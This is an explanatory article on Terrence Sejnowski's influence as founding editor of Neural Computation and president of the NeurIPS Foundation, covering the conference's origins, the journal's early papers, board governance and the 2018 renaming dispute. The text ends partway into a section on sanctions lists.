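# Terrence Sejnowski as editor of Neural Computation and president of the NeurIPS Foundation

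## Sejnowski and the start of the NeurIPS conference

Terrence Sejnowski is an American computational neuroscientist who uses mathematical models and simulation to study how brains process information. He trained as a physicist, completing his doctorate at Princeton under John Hopfield in 1978, then moved into biology through postdoctoral posts at Princeton and Harvard Medical School. According to the Simons Foundation's *Terry Sejnowski, Ph.D*, he joined Johns Hopkins University in 1982 and left for San Diego in 1988. He now holds a chair at the Salk Institute, a centre for biological research in La Jolla, California. His best-known early work is the Boltzmann machine, a learning method that he and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton published with David Ackley in 1985. NETtalk, a program that learned to turn written text into speech, followed. The Salk Institute's *Terrence Sejnowski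 elected to the Royal Society and the American Philosophical Society* (2025) features both prominently in its account of his career.

Sejnowski founded the journal *Neural Computation* in 1989 and still edits it. Since 1993 he has also been president of the NeurIPS Foundation, the non-profit corporation that owns and runs the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. The conference, abbreviated NIPS until November 2018 and NeurIPS since, is among the main places where researchers in artificial intelligence publish, and it drew more than 16,000 registrants in 2024. Someone in these posts may be a gatekeeper, a person who decides which work a field publishes, who selects it, or what rules they follow. How far Sejnowski has been one depends partly on the conference's origins, because other people built it before he took it over.

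### Why neural networks had few outlets

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, the strength of that connection, then adds the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold. To teach the network to tell a handwritten 3 from an 8, a programmer supplies labelled examples instead of writing a rule, and the program adjusts its weights slightly after each error.

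Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s worked this way with a single layer of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt proved that, given enough examples, the procedure would find weights that sorted the inputs correctly, if such weights existed. They exist only when a flat boundary can divide the two categories, as a straight line might divide two clusters of dots on a page. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in *Perceptrons* (1969) how much this requirement excluded. Networks with several layers do not have this limit, but Minsky and Papert doubted that anyone would find a way to train them. According to Sejnowski's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), many researchers took the doubt as final and abandoned the field until the 1980s.

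The Boltzmann machine was one way out. The trouble with training inner layers is that the examples give the right output for the whole network and nothing about what any inner unit should be doing. Hinton and Sejnowski's method compares the network in two conditions, once with data fixed on its outer units and once running freely, which they called the sleep state. For two connected units *i* and *j*, whose states *s* are 1 when on and 0 when off, the rule is:

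change in weight ∝ (average of *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ with data) − (average of *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ running freely)

A connection grows stronger if its two units are on together more often with the data than without. Each change uses information from only those two units, which made the method attractive as a model of the brain. But it was slow, and Sejnowski says that backpropagation, a training method developed around the same time, was much more efficient. Backpropagation passes errors backwards through the layers.

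There was no obvious place to publish work like this. Stephen Grossberg, who had modelled brain circuits mathematically since the late 1950s, recalls in *Towards building a neural networks community* (2010) that *Vision Research* and *Psychological Review* routinely returned papers without review. He says the editors told him that they did not publish "that sort of thing". Grossberg is a partisan witness, since he was describing his own papers and has long argued that he anticipated other people's discoveries. Some of the refusals may have been due to the papers themselves. But the field was plainly tiny. Grossberg also mentions a week-long tutorial conference in Scottsdale, Arizona, in 1983, which counted as large with about 50 modellers.

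James Bower, a neurobiologist who helped to organise the first NeurIPS, remembers that the leading figures of AI also strongly resisted self-learning networks, because nobody could give the kind of explanation they wanted of how the networks worked. In *"Experienced" history of Neural Networks* (2024), a message to a neuroscience mailing list, he credits Hopfield's network model of the early 1980s with reviving interest despite this resistance.

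### From a Caltech workshop to Denver

The conference also began with Hopfield's model. In 1982 Yaser Abu-Mostafa, then at the start of his career at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), organised a workshop there to discuss it, and 75 people came. Fesenmaier's account of what followed, in *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*, relies mainly on Abu-Mostafa. Small gatherings continued for two more years. In 1986, Bell Labs and Abu-Mostafa's former adviser, Demetri Psaltis, hosted a meeting in Santa Barbara that drew about 150 people. Abu-Mostafa told Fesenmaier that its size convinced the organisers they had "serious business" on their hands.

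Accounts differ about that 1986 meeting. In a common version, it took place at Snowbird, a Utah ski resort where Caltech and Bell Labs ran an annual invitation-only meeting on neural networks, and the participants proposed a larger, open conference. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who first went to Snowbird in 1988, likewise writes in The Transmitter's *The origins of COSYNE* that NeurIPS "evolved from Snowbird". Since both versions name the same two hosts, they may describe two meetings in one series. Fesenmaier's chronology has a gap at 1985. Possibly the Santa Barbara meeting took place that year and the Snowbird meeting the next, which would fit everything except Abu-Mostafa's date, but this is a guess.

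The first NeurIPS took place at the Sheraton Denver Tech Center from 8 to 12 November 1987, and a workshop at the Copper Mountain ski resort ran until 15 November, according to the catalogue entry for the IEEE (1987) programme. About 600 people came. The organisers had planned to hold the conference in Boulder but switched to Denver at the last minute.

Edward Posner and Abu-Mostafa were in charge. Posner, a mathematician and senior technologist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages for NASA, ran the conference that year as general chair. Abu-Mostafa directed the selection of papers as program chair. Posner had good connections in the Information Theory Group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sponsored the meeting. Abu-Mostafa explains on Caltech's page *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)* that the title has "Information Processing" rather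 than "Computation" because of this sponsorship. He adds that the organisers nearly dropped the name because of its acronym. Bower and Larry Jackel acted as go-betweens with the neuroscientists and the physicists. Dana Anderson edited the proceedings, *Neural information processing systems* (1988), which came to 871 pages.

In 1987 Abu-Mostafa invited Sejnowski and the Caltech engineer Carver Mead to open the conference, Mead for the engineering side of the subject and Sejnowski for the biological side. Sejnowski spoke on "Biological Applications of Neural Network Models". Hopfield had supervised Sejnowski's doctorate, and Sejnowski was a visiting professor at Caltech that year. After the conference, Posner and Abu-Mostafa asked him to organise the 1988 one.

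The people who ran the first NeurIPS meeting do not describe Sejnowski as the conference's founder, though some web pages do. Welcoming the 2020 conference, Sejnowski himself said only that he had been involved "since the very beginning" and had been president since 1993. In the same speech he said that NeurIPS had started out small and invitation-only, but he was probably thinking of Snowbird, since Zador says that NeurIPS, unlike Snowbird, was open to all. NeurIPS was certainly inviting papers from anyone by 1990, when *NIPS-90 CALL For Papers* (Hanson, 1990) advertised for submissions on a public internet newsgroup.

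### Rivals, and a corporation

A bigger meeting than NeurIPS also started in 1987. Grossberg chaired the first International Conference on Neural Networks in San Diego, also under the IEEE, and almost 2,000 people attended. He had just started a journal, *Neural Networks*, and in his San Diego lecture he announced a learned society, the International Neural Network Society, which signed up 3,071 members in 14 months. The society and the IEEE were soon competing to run the field's conferences and journals. Wallich called this a "custody battle" in *Two Societies Wage War Over Fertile Turf Of Hot, Young Field*. Bower also remembers a rivalry between NeurIPS and the society.

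Posner took part in the settlement. Minutes in the IEEE Neural Networks Council's *1988 Documents* (1988) record that an IEEE committee met in the Denver conference hotel on the evening of 28 November 1988, during the second NeurIPS. The committee's chairman named Posner to a five-member group to negotiate with the society. By late December the committee had voted to merge the San Diego series with the society's own annual meeting and budgeted for 2,000 registrants at the joint conference of 1989. NeurIPS stayed out of the merger and remained a smaller event. An author whom NeurIPS rejected in those years could therefore submit work elsewhere, and whoever ran NeurIPS controlled one of several ways into the field.

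The conference began under the IEEE's name and later got its own corporation. Hanson's 1990 call for papers still has "IEEE Conference" in its title, but the 1994 call does not. This fits the charity database Cause IQ, which gives 1992 as the year the foundation was formed. Fesenmaier credits Posner with establishing it. The foundation is a non-profit corporation registered in California, with tax-exempt charitable status. Siviq's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Inc*, a summary of its tax return for the year to May 2017, gives its address as 10010 North Torrey Pines Road, La Jolla, which is also the Salk Institute's address.

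An organization's form affects who controls it. Grossberg wanted his society to have "democratic procedures for electing its leaders", and its members could in principle vote a president out, while the NeurIPS Foundation is governed by a board.

Posner led the new corporation only briefly. Caltech's *Edward C. Posner* (1993) reports that a truck struck and killed him as he cycled to work on 15 June 1993. Sejnowski succeeded him that year, and NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (2026) confirms that he is still president.

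### How journals and conferences choose papers

A journal takes submissions all year round. An editor reads each one first and can return it immediately, as happened to Grossberg. Otherwise, the editor sends it to two or three specialists, who advise on whether to publish it and what to fix. The author revises it, sometimes more than once, and an editor decides whether to publish it. The editor-in-chief has final responsibility and may keep the job for decades.

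Conference submissions arrive all at once, and a temporary committee has a few months to sort them before it dissolves. The procedure at NeurIPS in 2014 is well documented because that year's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, ran an experiment on it. Each of the 1,678 submissions went to at least three reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who looks after a batch of papers. Authors could reply to the reviews, and the area chairs and program chairs then settled the decisions in video calls. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence split the reviewers at random into two committees, sent about 170 papers to both, and accepted any paper that either committee wanted.

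When the program chairs of 2021 repeated the experiment, the two committees disagreed on 23% of the shared papers, and one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Places were scarce even in the early years. Lazzaro (1994), an area chair that year, wrote in a note to hearing researchers that about 5% of submissions became talks and about 20% became posters. With so few places and so much chance in the reviewing, acceptance depends a good deal on who reviews a paper, and it would be hard for any one person to control the outcome paper by paper.

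But a gatekeeper need not touch a single paper. Three sorts of power are worth keeping apart:

- **Choosing papers** is ruling on individual submissions, as Abu-Mostafa did in 1987.
- **Choosing the people who choose** is appointing editors, chairs and reviewers. Posner and Abu-Mostafa did this when they gave the 1988 conference to Sejnowski.
- **Setting the rules** covers who may submit, how reviewing works and what an acceptance is worth. Abu-Mostafa made such a rule when he declared posters equal to talks, and he presented his own only paper as a poster to show that he meant it.

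A decision on a paper affects that paper, while a rule applies to every submission until somebody changes it. An appointment shapes a year's programme, but only loosely, since the appointee may have other ideas. A journal's editor-in-chief can decide on papers, make appointments and set rules all at once. At a conference like NeurIPS, the program chairs choose the papers and leave after a year, so lasting influence is more likely to come through appointments and rules.

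The division was not absolute. In 1987 Abu-Mostafa wanted to reject a paper by one of the conference's organisers, but Posner, the general chair, overruled him on behalf of the organiser, a colleague, saying "you can't go through life like this". Abu-Mostafa says this was the only time it happened.

An early change at NeurIPS hints that Sejnowski's own tastes had limited influence on its programme. Zador found that by the mid-1990s the conference had turned to pure machine learning and neuroscience had become an afterthought, so he started a new meeting for the people it no longer served. This shift happened in the first years of Sejnowski's presidency, even though he was a neuroscientist. Zador may have felt the change more strongly than most, and Lazzaro was still assuring hearing researchers in 1994 that neuroscience was well received at the conference. Sejnowski may not have minded the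 change, but if he was trying to keep the programme close to his own subject, he did not succeed.

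## Neural Computation, the journal he founded in 1989

The field already had a journal, Grossberg's *Neural Networks*, when Sejnowski started *Neural Computation*. In *Towards building a neural networks community*, Grossberg dates the first issue of *Neural Networks* to 1987. MIT Press published the first issue of *Neural Computation* in the spring of 1989, and the IEEE brought out a third journal a year later. A shortage of outlets therefore only partly explains why Sejnowski started his journal.

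The first issue apparently carried no manifesto. It opens with a 38-page review of speech recognition by Richard Lippmann, according to *Neural Computation, Volume 1*, a contents list in the computer science bibliography dblp, though such lists sometimes leave out editorials. Sejnowski's reasons for founding the journal therefore have to be partly inferred. MIT Press was an obvious partner. It had published *Perceptrons*, and in 1986 it published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume collection that made backpropagation widely known and included a chapter by Hinton and Sejnowski on the Boltzmann machine. Using a university press also kept him independent of the engineering societies and let him use the word "Computation", which the conference had avoided.

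He also answered to fewer people than Grossberg did. *Neural Networks* became the official journal of three learned societies, one American-led, one European and one Japanese, each with its own editorial office. *Neural Computation* has a publisher and an editor-in-chief but no society membership. Grossberg stepped down as editor at the end of 2010. Sejnowski was in his thirty-eighth year as editor in 2026, and UC San Diego's *Terrence ‘Terry’ Sejnowski* still lists the post among his positions. MIT Press could presumably replace him, since a journal's owner usually can.

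Sejnowski has the final say on the journal's content, while MIT Press handles publication and rights. An old MIT Press author agreement let authors post only manuscript versions online during the first year after publication. Sejnowski's laboratory at the Salk Institute hosts the agreement on its website, so his staff probably handled some of the journal's paperwork.

The journal publishes reviews, full-length research articles and short communications. Paper lengths already varied widely in 1989. Halbert White's statistical account of learning was 40 pages long and Eduardo Sontag's note on threshold units was three, while the average was about 11.

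The IEEE's journal had a different emphasis. Herb Rauch introduced *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* in March 1990 with an editorial, *The Inauguration of a New Publication* (1990), in which he promised rapid publication and told authors that "emphasis will be given to artificial neural networks". Ten IEEE societies backed it, from Circuits and Systems to Robotics and Automation, and only one of them, Engineering in Medicine and Biology, had much to do with living things. Relations between the two journals were not hostile, however. Rauch's advisory board included Hopfield and Carver Mead, and Mead had a paper in the first issue of *Neural Computation*. Authors whom Sejnowski rejected in 1990 could submit to at least two other specialist journals.

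### The first volume

Volume 1 has 51 papers in four issues. A rough sort by title and subject gives these counts:

| Group | Papers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain: how animals and people see, move or remember | 16 | Barlow on unsupervised learning; Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge on the neocortex |
| Machine: networks, chips and training methods built to do a task | 22 | LeCun and colleagues on zip codes; Tesauro on a backgammon program |
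| Theory: mathematical results about networks in general | 13 | Hinton on Boltzmann learning; Baum and Haussler on generalisation |

Another reader might classify half a dozen of these papers differently. John Lazzaro and Mead's paper, for example, is counted here as machine, though the silicon chip they built to locate sounds used a design copied from the owl's brain. But no reasonable sorting would make Neural Computation an engineering journal like Rauch's or a pure neuroscience journal.

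The best-known paper of the volume is by Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, who trained a network by backpropagation to read handwritten digits from zip codes on mail. A network that learns separate weights for every part of an image needs many examples. LeCun's group made the units in a layer share weights, so that the same small detector, for a stroke or a corner, scanned the whole image. The network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights to learn. After training on 7,291 digits, it misread 5% of 2,007 new ones. Networks that share weights this way, now known as convolutional networks, later became the standard tool for recognising images.

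Eric Baum and David Haussler asked in the same volume how many examples a network needs before good results on the training data guarantee good results on new data. For a network with *W* weights and a tolerated error rate *ε*, their answer was roughly:

number of examples ≈ *W* / *ε*

leaving out a logarithmic factor. By that formula LeCun's network would have needed about 195,000 digits for an error rate of 5%, some 27 times as many as it had. The two results don't conflict, because Baum and Haussler's guarantee has to hold for the worst possible data and they analysed a simpler kind of network. But a reader of volume 1 could see that practice was running well ahead of what anyone could prove.

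Hinton's paper dealt with the slowness of the Boltzmann machine, whose units switch at random and have to run for a long time before their averages settle. Other researchers had sped it up by giving each unit a steady value between 0 and 1 and using the product of two units' values in place of the measured average:

average of *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ ≈ (average of *s*ᵢ) × (average of *s*ⱼ)

This worked in simulations, but nobody had shown why. Hinton proved that, except at rare jumps, the shortcut still changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

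The journal's papers on the brain were just as ambitious. Horace Barlow, a vision physiologist, asked how an animal can use sensory information that arrives without reward or punishment. He argued that regularities in this information let the brain model what usually happens, so that anything unexpected stands out. Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge recorded from inside single neurons in the visual cortex of cats and modeled the responses with a circuit of three populations of cells. In this circuit, cortical neurons receive most of their excitation from other cortical neurons and comparatively little from the eye by way of the thalamus. They proposed that the same basic circuit might repeat across the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet.

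None of the 51 papers is by Sejnowski. Many are by people he knew, including Hinton, Mead, Abu-Mostafa and Jackel. Christof Koch, a Caltech neuroscientist, is an author of three. An editor starting a journal has to ask people for papers, and the long reviews that open the issues appear to have been invited, so Sejnowski's acquaintances very likely shaped the volume. The field was so small that most of the good authors would have been people he knew, so this need not have been favouritism.

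We can't tell from the contents list whether Sejnowski favored his friends, because the list would look the same if he had turned away equally good papers by strangers. Testing for bias would require the journal's records of who submitted papers, what the reviewers recommended, and how often he overruled them for friends and for others. It would also help to know what happened to the rejected papers, since a rejection did much less harm if a good paper went to *Neural Networks* six months later than if the work ended there.

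### Three later papers

Several of the journal's later papers became classics, and they bear on how much its editor's decisions mattered.

In 1995 Anthony Bell and Sejnowski published *An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution*. Suppose that several people talk at once in a room with as many microphones as speakers. Each microphone picks up a different mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover each voice without knowing how they were mixed. Bell and Sejnowski multiplied the vector of recordings *x* by a matrix of weights *W* and squashed each result into an output *y* between 0 and 1. They then adjusted the weights to make the outputs carry as much information as possible, leaving out a bias term here:

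change in *W* ∝ (*W*ᵀ)⁻¹ + (1 − 2*y*)*x*ᵀ

The first term stops the outputs from becoming copies of each other, and the second keeps them from sticking near 0 or 1. Applied to speech, the method separated mixtures of up to ten speakers. It assumes that the sources are statistically independent and that the sounds mix without delays or echoes, which is rarely true in a real room. These assumptions fit signals from scalp electrodes better, and neuroscientists widely adopted the method to remove eye blinks and muscle noise from recordings of brain activity. Others had already formulated the problem, known as independent component analysis. Neuronline's *Q&A with a Computational and Theoretical Neuroscience Pioneer* accordingly credits Sejnowski with helping to develop the algorithm.

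Recurrent networks feed their own activity back to themselves, so they can handle sequences. In the journal's first volume, Ronald Williams and David Zipser described a way to train them, but over long sequences the error signal usually fades as it passes backwards. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, less than a thirty-thousandth is left after 100 steps. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997) solved this problem by adding memory cells that pass the error back unchanged and gates that learn when to store something and when to release it. Their networks could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. The design, known as LSTM, was a mainstay of speech recognition and machine translation until transformers, the design behind today's large language models, displaced it after 2017.

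According to a popular story, which may well be true, NeurIPS rejected an early version of the LSTM paper in 1995. The conference accepted a short LSTM paper by the same two authors in 1996, a year before Neural Computation published the full one. The conference version was seven pages long and the journal version was 46.

*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), by Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh, helped revive interest in networks with many layers, which most researchers then found too hard to train. The three trained the network one layer at a time, using a simplified Boltzmann machine for each layer and feeding its activity to the next as data. After a final round of adjustment, the network misread 1.25% of the digits in a standard test, against about 1.4% for the best comparable method. Researchers later found that with more data and faster chips they could mostly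 skip the layer-by-layer stage, so the paper's lasting effect was to persuade people that deep networks were worth another try.

One of these papers is by the editor and another is by his old collaborator, on a model derived from one they had invented together, but both results held up when other researchers worked with them. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal reported at NeurIPS in 2006 that layer-by-layer training also worked with other kinds of unit. Bell and Sejnowski had also presented a shorter version of their method at NeurIPS in 1994, a year into Sejnowski's presidency, so he held senior posts at both the journal and the conference that published the work.

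LeCun's group also had a paper on digit recognition at the 1989 conference. The journal was seldom the only place to publish this sort of work. Its main contribution was room for the full derivation and experiments, which would not fit in a conference paper of about eight pages. Sejnowski's choices probably affected how thoroughly researchers could read about these ideas more than whether they heard of them.

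In the late 1990s MIT Press began reprinting papers from the journal in a series of books. Sejnowski co-edited two of them, *Neural Codes and Distributed Representations* with Abbott and *Unsupervised Learning* (1999) with Hinton, and helped select the papers. MIT Press advertised the reprints as the "most significant papers" of the journal's first nine years, and the journal as the leading one in its field, but the selection was made partly by the journal's own editor.

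### The conference moves away from the brain

Anthony Zador recalls in The Transmitter that, as a postdoctoral researcher with Charles Stevens, he began to miss the exchange of ideas he had once found at NeurIPS. Stevens, who had written on the cortex in volume 1 of Neural Computation, ran his laboratory at the Salk Institute. Zador, one of the neuroscientists the conference had lost, was therefore working at the same institute as its president, Sejnowski.

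In 1996 Zador held a small invitation-only meeting, Neural Information and Coding, in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He wanted theorists and experimentalists to talk to each other, and gave experimentalists most of the talks because he thought equations would drive them away. The meeting moved between ski resorts for some years, and Alexandre Pouget and others joined as organisers. In 2004 they opened it to everyone as Computational and Systems Neuroscience, or COSYNE, with 200 participants at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The next year they borrowed the format of NeurIPS, with a main meeting in a city followed by workshops at a ski resort. COSYNE now draws more than 1,000 people, and its organisers limit its size so that everyone can attend the same talks.

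Other neuroscientists had set up their own meeting and journal earlier. Bower, who had helped organise the first NeurIPS, traces CNS, a separate computational neuroscience meeting, to those early days. He was also one of the six editors who launched the *Journal of Computational Neuroscience* in June 1994 with a short *Editorial* (Rinzel, Miller and colleagues, 1994). The journal's current *Aims and scope* requires papers to include a model and address some aspect of brain function, and excludes those that merely use machine learning to analyse neural data.

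*Neural Computation* still covers both neuroscience and "neurally inspired information processing systems", much the same mixture as in 1989, according to an official description reproduced on MyHuiban's page for prospective authors. Sejnowski has run the journal throughout, and an editor-in-chief can keep a subject in by continuing to accept papers on it. NeurIPS changes its program chairs every year, so its contents depend far more on who submits papers. This contrast is consistent with Sejnowski having had more control over the journal than over the conference, although a statement of scope is weaker evidence than a count of what the journal published in each decade.

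In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra analysed citations and found that the connection between the two fields is growing but remains narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. The fields that the journal spans now overlap less than they did when the same people went to the same meetings.

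The journal's standing is respectable. MyHuiban gives an impact factor of 2.9, meaning that papers from the previous two years drew about three citations each in a year. Researcher.Life's *Aims and Scope of Neural Computation* gives 2.207 for 2014, so the impact factor seems to have risen somewhat, though MyHuiban's figure is undated. Researcher.Life also reports a SNIP of 1.9, a measure that adjusts for how heavily each field cites, with 1 being about average. The journal's h-index is 174, meaning that 174 of its papers have at least 174 citations each. The h-index can only grow, and it largely reflects old papers.

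The biggest change has been the decline in the journal's share of the field. It went from quarterly to monthly, while NeurIPS grew until it accepted more than 4,000 papers in 2024 alone. Sejnowski makes the same decisions as he did in 1989, but they now cover a very small part of the published work on neural networks, rather than a sizeable one.

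## What the foundation's president controls, and the disputes of 2018 and 2026

The conference grew while the journal's share of the field shrank. Paper Copilot's *NIPS Statistics* lists 90 papers for 1987 and 143 for 1990. By 2020 researchers were submitting almost 9,500 papers a year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. In 2025 they submitted 21,575, of which the program chairs accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). For 2026 the organisers spread the meeting over Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS (2026) announced that they had accepted 102 of 477 proposals for workshops, the smaller meetings attached to the main one.

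Sejnowski's post does not allow him to choose papers, and there are too many for him to do so anyway. He shares any say over appointments and rules with a board.

### Who decides what

The board appoints a senior program chair, who for 2026 is Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard. She assembled the team of program chairs in discussion with the board. The two general chairs, Hsuan-Tien Lin and Razvan Pascanu, recruited nearly everyone else after an open call that drew hundreds of applications. They wrote in *Meet the Organizing Team Behind NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) that the board "reviewed and advised on all these choices" before anyone received a formal invitation. A general chair would probably hesitate to invite someone the board had advised against, though the board's advice is not quite a veto.

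The program chairs choose the papers and judge cases in which authors and reviewers secretly trade favours. Their rulings in these cases are final under the NeurIPS main track handbook (2026).

Lin and Pascanu do not describe Sejnowski as having a separate part in any of this. Under California law, a charity's board directs its affairs, and the officers act under the board's authority. A president can still have considerable influence by setting agendas or by knowing more than anyone else in the room, but his formal power depends on the bylaws. The foundation does not seem to publish its bylaws, so outsiders can't tell how the board elects its president or whether his term has a limit.

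The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a similar event with its own corporation, is more open about this. It publishes bylaws that let members vote on trustees. John Langford, a researcher who served on its board, lists several elected colleagues, including the president, and describes his own post of president-elect as a two-year position, so the presidency changes hands regularly.

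Ordinary members of the NeurIPS board do serve terms. NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2020* (2020) lists one member with a term ending that year and another with a term beginning in 2021. The three officers listed in NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2019* (2019), Sejnowski, the treasurer Marian Stewart Bartlett and the secretary Michael Mozer, still held their posts in 2026. Of the nine ordinary members of 2019, only Corinna Cortes remained on the board, and the other eight had moved to the advisory board.

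New board members tend to have just run the conference. NeurIPS's *Organizing Committee* for 2024 lists two general chairs, a senior program chair and four program chairs. Four of these seven were on the board by 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2025* (2025). Lin and Pascanu joined for 2026. The board picks, or at least approves, the people from whom it later draws its members. This is a sensible way to find people who know the work, but it leaves authors and attendees with no obvious way to vote anyone out.

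Eight of the 15 officers and members whom NeurIPS lists for 2026 give a company as their affiliation. Sejnowski is not one of the eight, four of whom work for Google. In 2019, four of 12 gave a company, and the increase may only reflect how much of the field now works in industry.

The foundation also has far more money than it used to. Its revenue rose from $0.87 million in the year to May 2012 to $10.8 million in the year to May 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. Over the same period its net assets rose from $1.3 million to $17.1 million, enough for about two years of spending. About 61% of the 2024 revenue came from its services, presumably mostly registration fees, and 25% from contributions, probably company sponsorship. Sejnowski (2020) said in his *2020 Press Statement* that half of the sponsors' support was going to travel awards and scholarships.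 The foundation can manage without sponsors for a while. In the year to May 2022, after an online conference, it received no contributions and lost $494,000, less than 4% of its reserves.

The foundation does not pay Sejnowski or its other officers. Mary Ellen Perry, its executive director in 2019 and 2020, was based at the Salk Institute, as Sejnowski is, so he was physically closer to the foundation's daily business than most of the board. This is weak evidence of how the board votes.

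### The name

The 1987 organisers knew that "nips" had been a derogatory word for Japanese people. Abu-Mostafa explains on Caltech's page that they kept the name because they thought the usage had long died out. The later trouble came mostly from a second meaning, slang for nipples. Around the 2017 conference, Elon Musk joked about the acronym on stage, participants wore lewd T-shirts, and an unofficial event beforehand was called TITS. Witten, Fertig and colleagues (2018) collected these incidents in *What's in a name?* and added that some students had reported receiving links to nips.com, a pornography site, from their faculty advisers.

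In March 2018 professors and students at Johns Hopkins University wrote to the organisers asking for a different name, according to Synced's *Name Flip-Flop*. The organisers said in April that they were considering it. They then sent a questionnaire to 23,300 people who had attended in the previous five years, and 2,270 answered, just under 10%. The Register's *Top AI conference NIPS won't change its name amid growing protest* has the full results. With the "agree" and "strongly agree" answers added together, and likewise the two kinds of disagreement, they come out as follows:

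| Respondents | For a change | Neutral | Against | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 130 (44%) | 47 (16%) | 117 (40%) | 294 |
| Men | 530 (28%) | 322 (17%) | 1,029 (55%) | 1,881 |
| Other or undisclosed | 14 (15%) | 9 (9%) | 72 (76%) | 95 |
| All | 674 (29.7%) | 378 (16.6%) | 1,218 (53.7%) | 2,270 |

On 22 October the board announced that it would keep the name. Gizmodo quoted its two reasons, that the polling "did not yield a clear consensus" and that "no significantly better alternative name emerged". The board promised other steps to make the conference more welcoming.

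Sejnowski defended the decision in public, always on behalf of the board. He told The Register that the board had made every effort to run an open and fair survey, though he acknowledged complaints that the wording could have been more precise. He said the board had read the written comments as well as the numbers, and had "focused almost exclusively on the responses and comments from female respondents". He also said the board had not ruled out reconsidering the name later.

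If the board did read the poll that way, its decision is harder to explain. Counting all responses equally would have made the decision easy, since 1,218 people opposed a change and 674 supported one. Among the 247 women who took a side, however, supporters led by 13. Even if women in the field were evenly split, a poll of that many would quite often produce a gap at least that large in one direction or the other. The board was therefore right that women disagreed with each other, but an even split doesn't favour the old name over a new one. The board kept NIPS because it in effect required a clear majority for change, a requirement that was its own choice and didn't follow from the poll.

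Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who was also a research director at Nvidia, told The Register that most respondents were men who had not faced harassment, and that a majority should not have settled an issue that affected a minority. She also made the argument in statistical terms in *What's in a name?*, a paper she wrote with Daniela Witten, Elana Fertig and Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google. The board had given one person's discomfort with the name the same weight as another person's wish to keep it. The paper compares this to a test that weights false positives and false negatives equally when one does much more harm than the other.

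They do not say how much more weight discomfort should have, but the poll lets us work out how much would have been enough. Let *h* be the harm of keeping the name to each person who wanted it changed, and *c* the cost of a change to each person who did not. The board should then change the name if:

*h* × (number for) > *c* × (number against)

If all respondents are counted, this holds when *h* is more than about 1.8 times *c* (1,218/674). If only women are counted, it holds when *h* is more than 0.9 times *c*, so equal weights are enough. Someone who thinks the name drove women out of the field will readily accept a ratio above 1.8, while someone who sees the complaint as a matter of taste will not.

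Witten and her co-authors don't mention, though, that some opponents had stronger objections than a preference for the status quo. One woman wrote in the survey that she found it offensive for the board even to consider a change, because it showed that they saw her "as a woman first and a scientist second". Another had experienced harassment and wanted the board to address it, but not in this way. For these two women, *c* was not small. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a doctoral student at Harvard, told The Register that a code of conduct, childcare and travel scholarships would make a real difference, and that she was pleased with the board's progress on them. Witten and her co-authors answered this sort of argument by saying that the board could do both.

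They also criticised the organisers for polling only people who had attended, which gave no vote to anyone the name had put off entirely. Sejnowski answered that everyone who had attended in the past five years could take part, which is true but does not address the objection. People put off by the name would presumably have leaned towards changing it, although nobody knows how many there were. Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, so the answers may not have represented even the attendees well.

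Two days after the announcement, Anandkumar started a petition with the hashtag #ProtestNIPS. It had nearly 2,000 signatures by mid-November. Dean signed it, as did Ian Goodfellow, another prominent researcher. Recursion Pharma, a sponsor, withdrew its support. Some people who agreed with Anandkumar kept quiet. One doctoral student told The Register that senior male colleagues had warned the whole laboratory not to get involved.

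Meanwhile Peter Henderson, a doctoral student at Stanford, had bought the address neurips.com and offered to hand it over whenever the board decided to switch. On 16 November the board adopted "NeurIPS", which had not been an option in the poll. In a letter that Gizmodo reprinted, the board wrote "We've caught up!", described the new acronym as having "sprung up organically", and said it had already been considering alternatives. Anandkumar was glad of the result but told Gizmodo she was disappointed that it had taken so much effort to convince the board.

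### The sanctions rule

The US government restricts dealings with foreign organisations through several lists, which differ in what they forbid. The strictest is the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, or SDN list. American organisations may not do business with anyone on it, and Eduardo Baptista of Reuters describes it as a tool often used against militants and drug traffickers. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which keeps this list, also keeps narrower ones. One covers Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chip maker SMIC, whose shares Americans may not buy because of the companies' links to China's military or surveillance industries. It does not prohibit other dealings with them, such as reviewing a Huawei engineer's paper.

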